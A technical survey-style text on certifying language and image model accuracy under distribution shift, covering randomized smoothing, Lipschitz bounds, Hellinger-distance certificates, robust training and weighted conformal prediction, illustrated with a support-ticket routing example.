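*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) applies randomized smoothing to populations. The smoothed model randomly alters each input once and answers from that one copy, without taking a majority vote. Let h̄(x, y) be the probability that this answer is right for input x with label y. The model's accuracy on a distribution is the average of h̄ over that distribution.

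The proof needs a concave function ψ that bounds the effect of distance between inputs. If two inputs are a distance d apart, the total variation distance between the distributions of their random copies must be at most ψ(d). Concave means that each further unit of distance raises ψ by no more than the one before.

1. Take one example and move it by d. The model is right on some copies and wrong on others, and moving the input only changes how likely each copy is. The chance of a right answer therefore changes by at most the total variation distance between the two sets of copies, which is at most ψ(d).

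2. Now shift the whole population by a Wasserstein distance of ε. By definition, there is a way to pair old and new examples so that the average distance within a pair is at most ε. Changing a label costs infinity, so both members of a pair have the same label. Averaging step 1 over the pairs shows that accuracy changes by at most the average of ψ(d).

3. Jensen's inequality states that for a concave function the average of ψ(d) is at most ψ of the average d. Accuracy therefore changes by at most ψ(ε).

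The argument holds for any network, including a transformer of any size. ψ depends only on the noise. The method calls the model once per input, while majority voting calls it thousands of times. However, its answers are random, so the same ticket sent twice could end up in different queues.

Because changing a label counts as an infinite distance, the theorem can only cover a new population that has the same share of each label as the old one. After the faulty update, technical tickets rise from 10% to 50%, which puts the new population at infinite distance from the old one. The theorem then gives no guarantee, even if each kind of ticket reads as it did before. The proofs in the next section use Hellinger distance and can cover such changes.

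### What the image experiments found

Kumar and colleagues tested the theorem on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They certified accuracy against changes in colour balance, hue, brightness and saturation. One certificate for the whole distribution used 100,000 random samples, held with 99.9% confidence and took about 25 seconds to compute.

For colour, they multiplied the red, green and blue channels by random factors whose base-2 logarithms were drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so an increase of one unit doubles a channel. This gives ψ(ε) = erf(ε / (2√2 σ)), where erf is the error function. With σ = 1, doubling the red in every photograph could lower accuracy by at most 38.3 percentage points.

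Some of the guarantees didn't weaken as the shift grew. When the model was given one randomly chosen colour channel, rescaled to full brightness, certified accuracy stayed at 87.1% for colour shifts of any size, because the rescaling cancels any change in that channel's strength. Text has simple equivalents. For example, a model that converts every ticket to lower case before processing it is guaranteed the same accuracy under any change in capitalization.

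The smoothed model's guaranteed accuracy was often higher than an ordinary model's measured accuracy under the same average shift, so the bounds were far from vacuous. Kumar and colleagues also tested an attack that left alone the photographs that needed the largest changes to be misclassified. Under this attack, the ordinary model's accuracy fell well below the smoothed model's guarantee.

They did not test their method on text, and the later conference version, *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, describes only image transformations. They caution that distance measures fixed in advance may not suit subtler changes, and they leave harder cases, such as changes in user preferences, for future work.

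### The same proof with deleted words

No version of this theorem appears to have been published for text. Huang and colleagues and the more recent *AdaptDel* (2025) both smooth by deleting words, but their certificates cover one text at a time. The components needed for the theorem already exist, and the unpublished calculation below illustrates how they would fit together.

Delete each word with probability 0.9. By the argument behind Huang and colleagues' certified radius, the total variation distance between the copies of two tickets that are d word edits apart is at most

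ψ(d) = 1 − 0.9^d.

This function is concave because each edit adds less than the one before. The first adds 10 points, the second 9 and the third 8.1. Suppose the model routes 90% of tickets correctly when it reads one damaged copy of each. The theorem then guarantees an accuracy of at least 90% − (1 − 0.9^ε) after a shift of ε edits on average. This lower bound is 80% at one edit and 49% at five. It falls to zero at about 22 edits, so it is vacuous at 50.

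A minor change can amount to fifty edits. If the new phone app adds a 50-word legal notice to every message, each ticket has 50 insertions. Staff would ignore the notice and the model might too, but the bound must also hold if it doesn't. Deleting 99% of words would limit the loss of accuracy to 39.5 points, but a 20-word ticket would then lose all its words in 82% of copies, so accuracy would be poor even before the shift.

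An uneven shift lowers accuracy by less than the bound allows. If half of the tickets change by ten edits and the rest by none, the average is five, but the loss is at most half of 65.1%, or 32.6 points, compared with the bound of 41.0 points when every ticket changes by five.

The size of the shift determines whether one random copy is better than a majority vote. Suppose 90% of the votes on every ticket are for the right queue. The majority vote is then always right before the shift, with a certified radius of four, and the earlier inequality gives a guarantee of 100% − ε/5.

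| Average edits per ticket | Guaranteed accuracy, one random copy | Guaranteed accuracy, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84.9% | 90% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 71% | 60% |
| 5 | 49% | 0% |

A majority vote is better than a model that reads one copy for small shifts and worse for large ones, because the vote fails all at once. After five edits to every ticket, the model that reads one copy would still be right at least 49% of the time, but the vote could be wrong every time.

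The starting accuracy of 90% can also be misleading, because a model that always answers "billing" reaches it too. The company would do better to compute a separate bound for each queue, with its own ε.

### The Lipschitz route

Another approach multiplies the size of the shift by the sensitivity of the model. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, state it as

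error on Q ≤ error on P + ε × L,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the input. "Error" here means an average loss whose value changes gradually, since a count of misrouted tickets would jump when the answer flips. One suitable loss equals 1 when the right queue has no lead over the other, and falls steadily to 0 when its lead reaches t. If one edit can change the lead by at most G, then L is G/t. With G = 1, t = 2 and an average of 0.2 edits, the shift adds at most 10 points.

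Gokavarapu and colleagues assume only covariate shift, which is too weak an assumption for their inequality to hold. The always-billing model is a counterexample. It ignores its input, so its Lipschitz constant is zero, and the inequality implies that no covariate shift can raise its error. But suppose that each ticket's text determines its queue, and that technical tickets rise from 10% to 50% of all tickets. This is then a covariate shift, and it raises the model's error from 10% to 50%.

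The mistake is in the step of the proof that compares the expected loss at two texts. That step uses the distribution of right answers at the first text for both, although a nearby text may have a different right answer. The inequality holds if each example keeps its label as it moves, as Sinha and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues assume. Otherwise the bound needs an extra term for how quickly the right answer changes from one text to the next.

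Even the corrected inequality is of little use unless L is small, which is hard to achieve in transformers. Their core layer, self-attention, computes each word's output as a weighted average of vectors for all the words, with weights that depend on products between those vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the standard version of this layer has no global Lipschitz constant.

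For example, suppose three words have vectors that are the single numbers 0, s and −s, and all of the layer's own weights are 1. The first word's product with every word is zero, so the three words get equal weight and the output is their average, zero. If we raise the first number slightly above zero, s gets more weight and −s gets less, and the output rises at a rate of 2s²/3 + 1/3 per unit of increase. That rate is 1 when s = 1, about 67 when s = 10 and about 6,667 when s = 100. Since s can be as large as we like, no constant limits the rate for all inputs.

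In a real model, s has a finite limit. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that the possible inputs are finite in number and therefore bounded, so every actual transformer has some finite constant. That constant can be very large, though. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the known bounds for inputs within a given radius, which grow with the length of the text and the square of the radius. For 100 words, a radius of 10 and weight matrices of size 1, one of the tighter formulas gives about 3,470 for a single layer. For two such layers in a row, the bounds multiply to about 12 million.

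Kim and colleagues proposed an alternative that computes the weights from distances between vectors. It has a Lipschitz constant over all inputs, though the bound grows slowly with the length of the text. It doesn't help with existing language models, because a model must be built and trained with it from the start.

Smoothing avoids this problem without constraining the transformer itself. When 90% of words are randomly deleted, one word edit can change the probability of a correct answer by at most 10 percentage points. The smoothed model therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 per word edit, even if the transformer's own constant is in the millions.

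### Shifts in the task itself

*Bigger Is Safer* concerns in-context learning when the distribution of tasks shifts, so the right answer to a given input may change. In the ticket example, the company could reassign refunds and put a few newly labelled tickets in the prompt. The proofs above exclude this kind of concept shift.

The theorem bounds the worst average loss over all task distributions within distance ε:

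worst loss ≤ normal loss + C₁ ε √(d/m) + C₂ ε²/√N + a term of order 1/N.

Here d is the number of input features, m is the size of each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer), N is the number of examples in the prompt, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. It follows that a model with heads four times as large can tolerate twice the shift, and that doubling the shift requires four times as many extra examples.

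The simplifications are severe. The model is a single layer of linear attention, which omits the step that turns attention scores into weights. Every task is a linear regression, in which the model predicts a number that equals a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and the regression weights follow a normal distribution. It isn't obvious how to describe real text, such as a sentence about a double charge, as a task of this kind.

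The role of m, the head size, is also puzzling. According to one of the lemmas, a fully trained model of this kind makes the same predictions as ridge regression, a classical statistical method whose formula doesn't contain m. Two fully trained models with different head sizes would then make identical predictions and have the same worst-case loss, even though a larger m can improve the bound.

In synthetic tests with head sizes m from 4 to 1,024, the tolerable shift grew roughly as m to the power 0.45, close to the predicted square root. Tests on 21 real language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters gave only qualitative evidence, which suggested that size can make a model more robust only if the model can already learn from its prompt. The theorem is better treated as a hypothesis about real language models than as a certificate of robustness for any of them.

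### Distances that follow meaning

Edit distance is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed, because adding a harmless legal notice counts as a large change and deleting a "not" counts as a small one. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) measures change by meaning instead. The paper studies CLIP, a family of models that turn both images and captions into vectors of length 1. CLIP classifies a photograph by choosing the label whose caption vector is most similar to the photograph's vector.

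To describe a change, they write two captions, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The two caption vectors define a plane. Yang and colleagues rotate the part of the photograph's vector that lies in this plane, from its starting angle towards the second caption, and leave the rest alone. At angle φ, the lead of one label over another is

A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

where A, B and C come from the photograph and the captions. Solving for the angles where a lead reaches zero gives every point at which the answer can change, without any sampling. For one photograph of gyoza, the answer stayed the same for the first 77% of the way to "triangular" and then became "samosa".

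The certificate is exact for the rotated vector, but a real photograph of triangular gyoza may have a different vector. To test this, Yang and colleagues generated series of images that changed gradually, and compared the share of each series that kept the original answer with the share of the rotation that did. The two shares differed by between 0 and 9.6 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset and the kind of change. With real photographs the gap was sometimes much wider, reaching 26.8 points for aircraft seen from different angles.

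Yang and colleagues also offer a version that allows the vectors of an image and its matching caption to differ by up to δ. An answer is then certified only if its lead over each rival label exceeds δ times the distance between the two labels' vectors. No answer can be certified once δ reaches 1, because no vector of length 1 can produce so large a lead. A δ of 1 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.5 between an image and its own caption, and matching pairs in CLIP often score lower than that. They tried a range of δ values but didn't estimate δ for real data.

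Each of these certificates covers one photograph, but the counting argument for edits works here too. If every photograph moves by an angle of at most φ along its own path, accuracy is at least the share of photographs that the model classifies correctly and certifies up to φ. A text version could use the same geometry, with descriptions of the queues as labels and a pair of phrases such as "a complaint" and "a complaint full of abbreviations" to define the change. But the company would have to name each change in advance, and the guarantee would cover only tickets whose vectors moved along the predicted path.

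## Proofs for changed proportions of familiar requests

Kumar and colleagues' theorem does not cover a rise in technical tickets from 10% to 30% of the total, even though the company has already tested its model on both kinds of ticket and only their proportions are new. Proofs about this kind of shift use ambiguity sets in which the texts stay the same and only their frequencies change.

### Weights instead of edits

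When the mix of billing and technical tickets moves from 90/10 to 70/30, each billing ticket becomes 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 times as common as at calibration, and each technical ticket becomes 0.3/0.1 = 3 times as common. These weights are density ratios, and a divergence measures how far they are from 1. The squared Hellinger distance, H², is 1 minus the average of √w over calibration tickets, where w is a ticket's weight. Here the average is 0.9 × 0.882 + 0.1 × 1.732 = 0.967, so H² is 0.033 and H is 0.18.

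A proof for all distributions within a Hellinger distance of 0.18 has to cover far more than changed mixes of two queues. For example, it has to cover a distribution in which the tickets that the model misroutes become several times as common.

### A bound from the mean and the variance

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, proved a bound that treats the model as a black box. Its inputs are the mean μ and variance σ² of the loss at calibration, the largest possible loss M, and the Hellinger radius ρ:

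worst loss ≤ μ + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) σ + ρ²(2 − ρ²) [M − μ − σ²/(M − μ)].

When ρ = 0, the bound equals μ. For small ρ, most of the increase comes from the middle term, and the bound grows by about 2.8σ per unit of ρ. It holds until it reaches M, after which it is vacuous.

The proof is easiest to follow for error rates. The square roots of a distribution's probabilities form a vector of length 1, because the probabilities add up to 1. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors is Σ√(pq), which equals 1 − H². The error rate is the sum of the squared entries for misrouted tickets, so it equals sin² of the angle between the distribution's vector and the nearest such vector with zeros in those entries.

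The ticket model's error of 3.8% corresponds to an angle of 11.2°. A Hellinger distance of 0.18 turns the vector by 14.8°. Even if it turns directly towards more errors, the new angle is at most 26.0°, so the error is at most sin²(26.0°), or 19.2%. No smaller bound holds for the whole set, because the error reaches 19.2% on a distribution in the set where every misrouted ticket is about five times as common and the others are slightly rarer.

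For other losses, Weber and colleagues add a third vector, the calibration vector with each entry multiplied by a function of the loss. The matrix of inner products among the three vectors (their Gram matrix) can't have a negative determinant. The mean, the variance and the Hellinger distance fix most of its entries, so this condition limits the remaining one. The idea comes from quantum chemistry.

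The next table shows the error-rate version applied to the ticket model and, for comparison, the simpler bound that adds the total variation distance to the original error.

| What changes | Hellinger distance | Error after the change | Hellinger bound | Total variation bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix becomes 70/30 | 0.18 | 7.4% | 19.2% | 23.8% |
| Mix becomes 60/40 | 0.26 | 9.2% | 28.1% | 33.8% |
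| Mix becomes 50/50 | 0.32 | 11.0% | 37.6% | 43.8% |
| 10% of tickets are on a new topic | 0.23 | at most 13.4% | 24.5% | 13.8% |
| 5% of tickets get a new right answer | 0.22 | at most 8.8% | 24.2% | 8.8% |

The last row is a concept shift, such as the reassigned refunds. The Wasserstein proofs in the previous section don't cover it, but Hellinger distance and total variation compare pairs of a text and its right answer, so a new answer counts as a new pair. Total variation gives much better bounds in the last two rows because the Hellinger sets are large enough to include a sixfold increase in the model's existing errors, though neither change involves such an increase. If the company knows both distances, it can compute both bounds and use the lower one.

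Weber and colleagues computed their bound with 99% confidence for large image classifiers and for two language models, BERT on Yelp reviews and DeBERTa on pairs of sentences. They then drew 100,000 random class mixes from Yelp and the CIFAR-10 photographs, some with classes removed or new ones added. The bound stayed clearly above the measured errors. They attribute this gap partly to the random draws missing the worst mix, and partly to the bound covering every other shift of the same size.

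The bound was much tighter for a classifier that had learned a shortcut. Weber and colleagues coloured the digits 0 to 4 green and 5 to 9 red, so the classifier could rely on colour, and then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. If a classifier starts with no errors and fails on every swapped digit, the bound on its error rate exactly equals the share of swapped digits.

### C-RAG and generated text

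*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) applies this bound to language models that write text. It studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up related examples and adds them to the prompt. The paper defines an answer's risk as 1 minus ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference text's wording appears in the answer in the same order. A correct answer in different words therefore counts as risky.

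For data without shift, the bound is calibrated on labelled examples. It is the highest true average risk that would still make a sample as good as the observed one reasonably likely. Two formulas give values for this bound, and the lower value is used. For a 3.8% error rate on 1,000 tickets, one of the formulas gives 5.5% with 95% confidence, compared with 7.7% from Hoeffding's inequality.

Theorem 2 extends this to any test distribution within Hellinger distance ρ. It uses a slightly simplified form of Weber and colleagues' bound and replaces the true mean and variance with sample estimates plus safety margins. Kang and colleagues' proof bounds the average risk over the shifted population, although they word the theorem as a guarantee for a single test input. An average risk below 30% still allows some answers to be entirely wrong.

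The theorem's bound is also looser than necessary. Midway through, the proof reaches a bound that holds with 95% confidence, then adds a second calibration step that raises the bound and lowers the confidence to 90%. For the 70/30 mix and 1,000 calibration tickets, the bound is 27.7% before that step and about 36.5% after it.

Kang and colleagues tested the theorem with Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, on four datasets:

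- AESLC, where the task is to write subject lines for emails
- CommonGen, where it is to build a sentence from given concepts
- DART, where it is to describe structured data
- E2E, where it is to describe restaurants.

On all four, the bound stayed above the measured risk, rose linearly with Hellinger distance and remained non-trivial up to a distance of 0.2. The middle term of the formula predicts the linear rise. Each shift reweighted existing test examples, so the tests fit this section's subject well but contain no new kinds of request.

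In the ticket example, the 70/30 mix is just inside that range, at a distance of 0.18, while the 60/40 mix (0.26) and the new topic (0.23) are outside it. At a distance of 0.2, technical tickets can grow from 10% to 32% of the total, or an unfamiliar topic can make up 7.8% of it. The 0.2 is specific to those four tasks, because the bound depends on the mean and variance of the losses. The ticket model has a true error of 3.8%, and its bound passes 50%, the error of a coin toss, at 0.41 and doesn't reach 100% until 0.90.

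Kang and colleagues also prove that retrieval is likely to lower the bound, even under shift. They assume a one-layer transformer that reads each retrieved example as a single token, whereas Llama-2-7B has 32 layers. Theorem 2 doesn't depend on that assumption. Their experiments support the conclusion better than the proof does, since retrieval lowered the calibrated bound on all four datasets with four retrieval methods.

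A company still has to supply ρ, and Weber and colleagues call estimating Hellinger distance from data largely an open problem. When only the mix of requests changes, the company can calculate the distance from each request type's share of the two queues, but somebody has to label the requests or estimate the shares first.

### When the company knows the groups

If only the proportions of the two queues change, the company can bound its error without using a distance between distributions. Its overall error is a weighted average of the queues' error rates, 2% and 20%, so it can't exceed 20% for any mix. The Hellinger bound for the 60/40 mix is already looser, at 28.1%.

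This advantage remains when the error rates are estimated from a finite sample. Suppose the 1,000 labelled tickets consist of 900 billing and 100 technical ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, the true error rates are below 6.5% on billing tickets and 33.6% on technical ones. For the 70/30 mix, this gives an upper bound of 0.7 × 6.5% + 0.3 × 33.6% = 14.6%. The same tickets give an upper bound of 7.7% on the overall error rate before the shift, and from that Weber and colleagues' formula gives a bound of 26.3% for the 70/30 mix.

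The lower figure also assumes that tickets within each queue still read as they did before. If technical tickets are now mostly about one confusing outage, the 33.6% bound may no longer hold for them. The smallest group also limits the guarantee, because with only 100 technical tickets, sampling error alone adds 13.6 points.

### Training for the worst mix

Researchers have used the same ambiguity sets to train language models. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019), by Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, begins by observing that extra training data can hurt. A model trained on Yelp reviews had a perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, of 32 on other reviews. When news made up 90% of the training sentences, the perplexity on reviews rose to 43.

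The training method topic CVaR prepares a model for every mix of topics in which none is more than 1/α times as common as in training. With α = 0.2, technical tickets could grow from 10% to 50% of the mix. An algorithm first sorts the training sentences into ten topics. During training, topic CVaR keeps a running average of the loss on each topic and gives the topics with the highest averages as much weight as the 1/α limit allows.

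When Oren and colleagues let the weights vary by sentence instead of by topic, perplexity exceeded 80, because the worst case could consist entirely of garbled sentences. They also had to measure each topic's loss against an estimate of how predictable that topic is. Otherwise training concentrated on news, which is harder to predict than reviews however good the model. With topic-level weights and this adjustment, topic CVaR lowered perplexity compared with ordinary training on the same mixture, by 5.5 points on reviews and by 4 points on hotel reviews, which were not in the training data.

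Robust training usually raises error on the original mix of requests. Suppose it cuts the ticket model's error on technical tickets from 20% to 12% but raises its error on billing tickets from 2% to 4%. Overall error on the original mix then rises from 3.8% to 4.8%, and the new model has a lower overall error only when technical tickets exceed 20% of the total.

None of this certifies the model yet, because training lowers an estimate of the worst-case loss on examples the model has already learned from, and that estimate may be too optimistic. To get a certificate, the company must fix the model and the groups, then evaluate the bound on held-out data, as in the calculation with 900 and 100 tickets. It also needs a loss with an upper limit. The usual training loss for language models has none, so neither Hoeffding's inequality nor Weber and colleagues' bound applies to it directly.

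### Robust training on preferences

Recent work applies distributionally robust optimization to preference data, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to make the better answer more likely relative to the other. The shift can be in the prompts people send or in which answers they prefer, and researchers disagree about which to guard against.

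Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, focus on changed prompts, using total variation sets. In each training batch, they shift weight towards the examples with the worst results. This improved average accuracy at predicting preferences on two datasets not used in training, with the clearest gains on reasoning. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, instead allow the whole distribution of prompts, answers and preferences to change, and offer a Wasserstein version and one based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that this protects against too much, because more data will reduce the uncertainty about prompts and answers, but people will still disagree about which answer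 is better.

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) gives groups, prompts and preferences a separate radius each. Jian and Yang tested the method on a benchmark built from emotion-labelled texts, sorted into six groups whose proportions then changed. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, accuracy on the worst group was 81.65% with their method, compared with 76.15% with DPO.

The group component, which is designed for changed proportions, did not produce most of that gain. Used alone, it reached only 76.76%, while the component that perturbs prompts reached 80.43%. On Llama-3.2-1B, the group component scored 83.39%, slightly below DPO's 83.44%. These results come from small models on one constructed benchmark, but they suggest that a method may not work for the reason its ambiguity set implies.

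The theorems in these papers concern training, not performance in use. Xu and colleagues show that the learned parameters approach the ideal robust ones at a rate of n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples, so halving the error bound takes 16 times as much data. Their proof covers log-linear policies, which are much simpler than a full language model. Jian and Yang prove a similar rate that depends on the smallest group. Their algorithm searches for the worst prompt by gradient ascent, which can miss it, so the computed loss may be lower than the true worst case.

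### Whether to move examples or reweight them

Weber and colleagues favour divergences because these require no information about the model's internals. They compare their Hellinger certificate with two Wasserstein certificates, including Sinha and colleagues', that rely on Lipschitz constants, which are hard to bound tightly for large networks. The comparison used two clouds of points in a plane and shifted every point by the same amount. Sinha and colleagues' certificate soon became vacuous as the shift grew. Both Wasserstein certificates loosened as the networks got wider or deeper, while the Hellinger certificate hardly changed.

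The argument for Wasserstein sets is that new data may share no support with the old, meaning that none of the new texts could have occurred before. If every customer starts swapping two letters, for example, the Hellinger bound can be vacuous. KL divergence is stricter still because it becomes infinite if any of the new traffic was previously impossible. Xu and colleagues' KL set therefore excludes traffic with even a few disputes from a new marketplace.

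This problem did not arise in Weber and colleagues' comparison because their clouds of points overlapped. Each cloud had a standard deviation of 1, so moving the points by 1 produced a Hellinger distance of only 0.34. If the clouds had been a tenth as wide, the same move would have produced a distance above 0.999. When people suddenly start using abbreviations, the change is closer to the second case because it produces texts that were very unlikely before.

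Their objection to Wasserstein sets is also weaker now. Kumar and colleagues' smoothing gives a Wasserstein guarantee for any black-box model, though the model has to work from corrupted inputs. The objection matters even less when only the proportions change. Jian and Yang point out that the Wasserstein distance between two mixes equals their total variation distance if every two groups are set a distance of 1 apart.

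A company that expects both new wording and new proportions can combine the two approaches. Suppose a proof based on edits limits the error after the app's launch to 10% for billing tickets and 30% for technical ones. If 60% of tickets are about billing and 40% are technical, the overall error is at most 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%. Marketplace disputes belong to neither group, so the company would have to count them all as errors. If they make up 10% of the traffic and the rest keeps the same mix, the bound rises to 0.9 × 18% + 10% = 26.2%.

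## Guarantees calibrated on samples and reweighted for new prompts

The bounds so far hold for every distribution in a set, so they have to allow for many shifts that will never happen. A company with labelled old tickets and unlabelled new ones can instead seek a guarantee for just the distribution its new tickets come from. Most methods for this build on conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s.

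### A threshold from past tickets

The common version, split conformal prediction, leaves the model unchanged and adds a threshold. Suppose the company accepts a 5% chance of missing the right queue and has 1,000 labelled tickets that were not used in training.

1. Give each of these tickets a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right queue. A high score means that the right queue got a low probability.
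2. Sort the scores and take the 951st smallest as the threshold. With n tickets and an allowed miss rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new ticket, return every queue whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the answer includes every queue with a probability of at least 30%. A ticket that the model rates 80% billing and 20% technical gets only "billing". A ticket rated 60% billing and 40% technical gets both queues, and the company could pass it to a person.

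The proof relies only on exchangeability, which means that reordering the 1,000 old tickets and the new one would not change their joint probability. The new ticket's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. The method misses the right queue only when that score lands in one of the top 50 places, which happens at most 50/1,001 = 4.995% of the time. This bound holds for any model, though a poor one returns both queues more often.

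### From missed answers to false claims

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from missed answers to other losses. Suppose a language model drafts replies to customers, and a filter deletes every claim whose confidence is below a cut-off λ. Let the loss L(λ) be 1 if a false claim survives and 0 otherwise. The company picks the lowest cut-off for which

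[ L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B ] / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss, here 1. With 1,000 checked replies and α = 5%, that is the lowest cut-off at which no more than 49 replies still contain a false claim.

The extra B stands in for the new reply's unknown loss. If we knew that loss, we could choose the lowest cut-off at which the 1,001 losses average at most α, and by exchangeability the new reply's expected loss would equal that average. Assuming the worst about the new reply can only make the cut-off stricter, and a stricter cut-off can't increase the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

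That last step fails for some natural measures of error. Suppose a draft has three true claims and one false one, so 25% of its claims are false. If the model is most confident about the false claim, a strict filter deletes the other three and leaves a reply that is 100% false. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for such losses the true risk can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) bound how far the risk can exceed the target when the company chooses among m cut-offs and the strictest one meets the target on average. The excess is at most about B√(log(2m)/2n), plus a smaller term. With 100 cut-offs and 1,000 replies, the total is 5.6 percentage points, so a 10% target guarantees only 15.6%. The paper also proves that no bound can shrink faster for this way of choosing the cut-off.

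### An average over prompts

Both guarantees hold on average over prompts, not for each particular prompt. If 90% of tickets are about billing and 10% are technical, a threshold with 95% coverage, meaning that 95% of the returned sets contain the right queue, might cover 97% of billing tickets but only 77% of technical ones, since 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%. The guarantee would still hold even though the returned sets would miss the right queue for 23% of technical tickets.

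Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) used conformal prediction to control false claims in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. They warn that factuality for one user or subject may differ a lot from the target, and that the guarantee also averages over the draw of the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration tickets, this second effect is small, and the true coverage of a threshold typically lies within about 0.7 points of 95%.

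The average over prompts matters more under drift. If the mix of tickets moves to 60/40, coverage with the same threshold falls to 0.6 × 97% + 0.4 × 77% = 89%. Factuality guarantees have the same problem. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that factuality could fall below its target when the claims used for calibration came from a different model.

### Counting scarce tickets more heavily

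If the company knows how the mix has changed, it can correct the threshold. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed the method, weighted conformal prediction, in 2019. It gives each calibration ticket a weight equal to its density ratio. The threshold becomes the smallest score s that satisfies

(total weight of calibration tickets with scores up to s) / (total weight of all calibration tickets + weight of the new ticket) ≥ 1 − α.

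The proof changes in one place. Suppose we see the 1,001 tickets without knowing which is the new one. Under exchangeability, each ticket is equally likely to be the new one, but after a shift the probability is proportional to the ticket's weight. The weighted ranking uses these probabilities, so coverage is again at least 1 − α.

If the mix of billing and technical tickets shifts from 90/10 to 60/40, each of the 900 billing tickets gets a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67, and each of the 100 technical tickets gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4. The threshold rises until the weighted coverage is 95%, for example with 99% of billing tickets and 89% of technical tickets covered.

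The standard version computes weights from the text alone and requires q(y | x) = p(y | x). This condition fails for ambiguous tickets such as "it won't go through" when the label proportions change. The company can then weight tickets by their queue instead, giving the new ticket a weight of 0.67 when testing "billing" and 4 when testing "technical".

Reweighting uses up data, because a few tickets now carry much of the total weight. The effective sample size measures the loss:

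n_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

For the 60/40 mix, the weights sum to 900 × 0.67 + 100 × 4 = 1,000, and their squares sum to 400 + 1,600 = 2,000. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 2,000 = 500, half the number of tickets the company labelled. The table shows how the effective sample size affects the margin that Hoeffding's inequality adds to a weighted error rate.

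| Mix in use | Billing weight | Technical weight | Effective sample size | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.9 points |
| 60/40 | 0.67 | 4 | 500 | 5.5 points |
| 50/50 | 0.56 | 5 | 360 | 6.5 points |
| 10/90 | 0.11 | 9 | 123 | 11.0 points |

If the sample error rates are 2% and 20%, the weighted sample error for the 60/40 mix is 9.2%, and adding the margin of 5.5% bounds the overall error at 14.7%. The separate bounds for each queue in the previous section give 17.3% for the same mix. They are looser because they hold for every mix at once, while the weighted bound holds only for the 60/40 mix.

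### When nobody has counted the new mix

Usually the company has to estimate the new proportions from unlabelled tickets. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to predict which group an input belongs to. In one version of their method, they average its predictions over a batch of new inputs to get a share λₖ for each group k, then choose the smallest threshold s for which

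Σ λₖ × mₖ(s) / (nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Here nₖ is the number of calibration examples in group k, and mₖ(s) is how many of them score at or below s. With shares of 60% and 40%, the sum for the tickets is 0.6 × m₁/901 + 0.4 × m₂/101.

They prove full coverage if the classifier's average prediction matches the true shares in every mix that might occur. They consider this condition easy to meet because well-trained classifiers tend to come close to meeting a stricter one. It is harder to meet when texts are ambiguous. For example, a classifier trained on the old mix correctly gives "it won't go through" a 90% chance of being about billing. In the 60/40 mix the correct figure is 60%, so the classifier would overestimate the share of billing tickets. If technical tickets are harder, the threshold would then be too low.

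### A topic with no past examples

Reweighting adds no information about tickets that the company has never labelled. Suppose marketplace disputes grow to 10% of the traffic, but only one of the 1,000 calibration tickets is a dispute. Its weight is 0.1/0.001 = 100, and the effective sample size falls to about 93. When a new dispute arrives, it also has a weight of 100, which is 100/1,100 = 9.1% of the total. The calibration tickets make up the other 90.9%, which is less than the required 95%, so no threshold is high enough and the method returns every queue.

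If the calibration set contains no disputes, the ratio estimated from it is infinite, and the result is again the full set of queues. That set is uninformative, and it is valid only if it includes the right queue. If the company has created a third queue for disputes and the model's options include only the other two, the full set leaves out the right queue for a dispute.

### Correcting for uncertain weights

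For free text, the weights are uncertain. The usual way to estimate them is to train a domain classifier, which predicts whether a text comes from the old data or the new. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives a text an 80% chance of being new, the estimated density ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) includes the error of this estimate in the guarantee. To choose a system prompt, the framework computes an upper bound on some measure of harm for each candidate and keeps the candidates whose bound is acceptable. The version for covariate shift has five steps.

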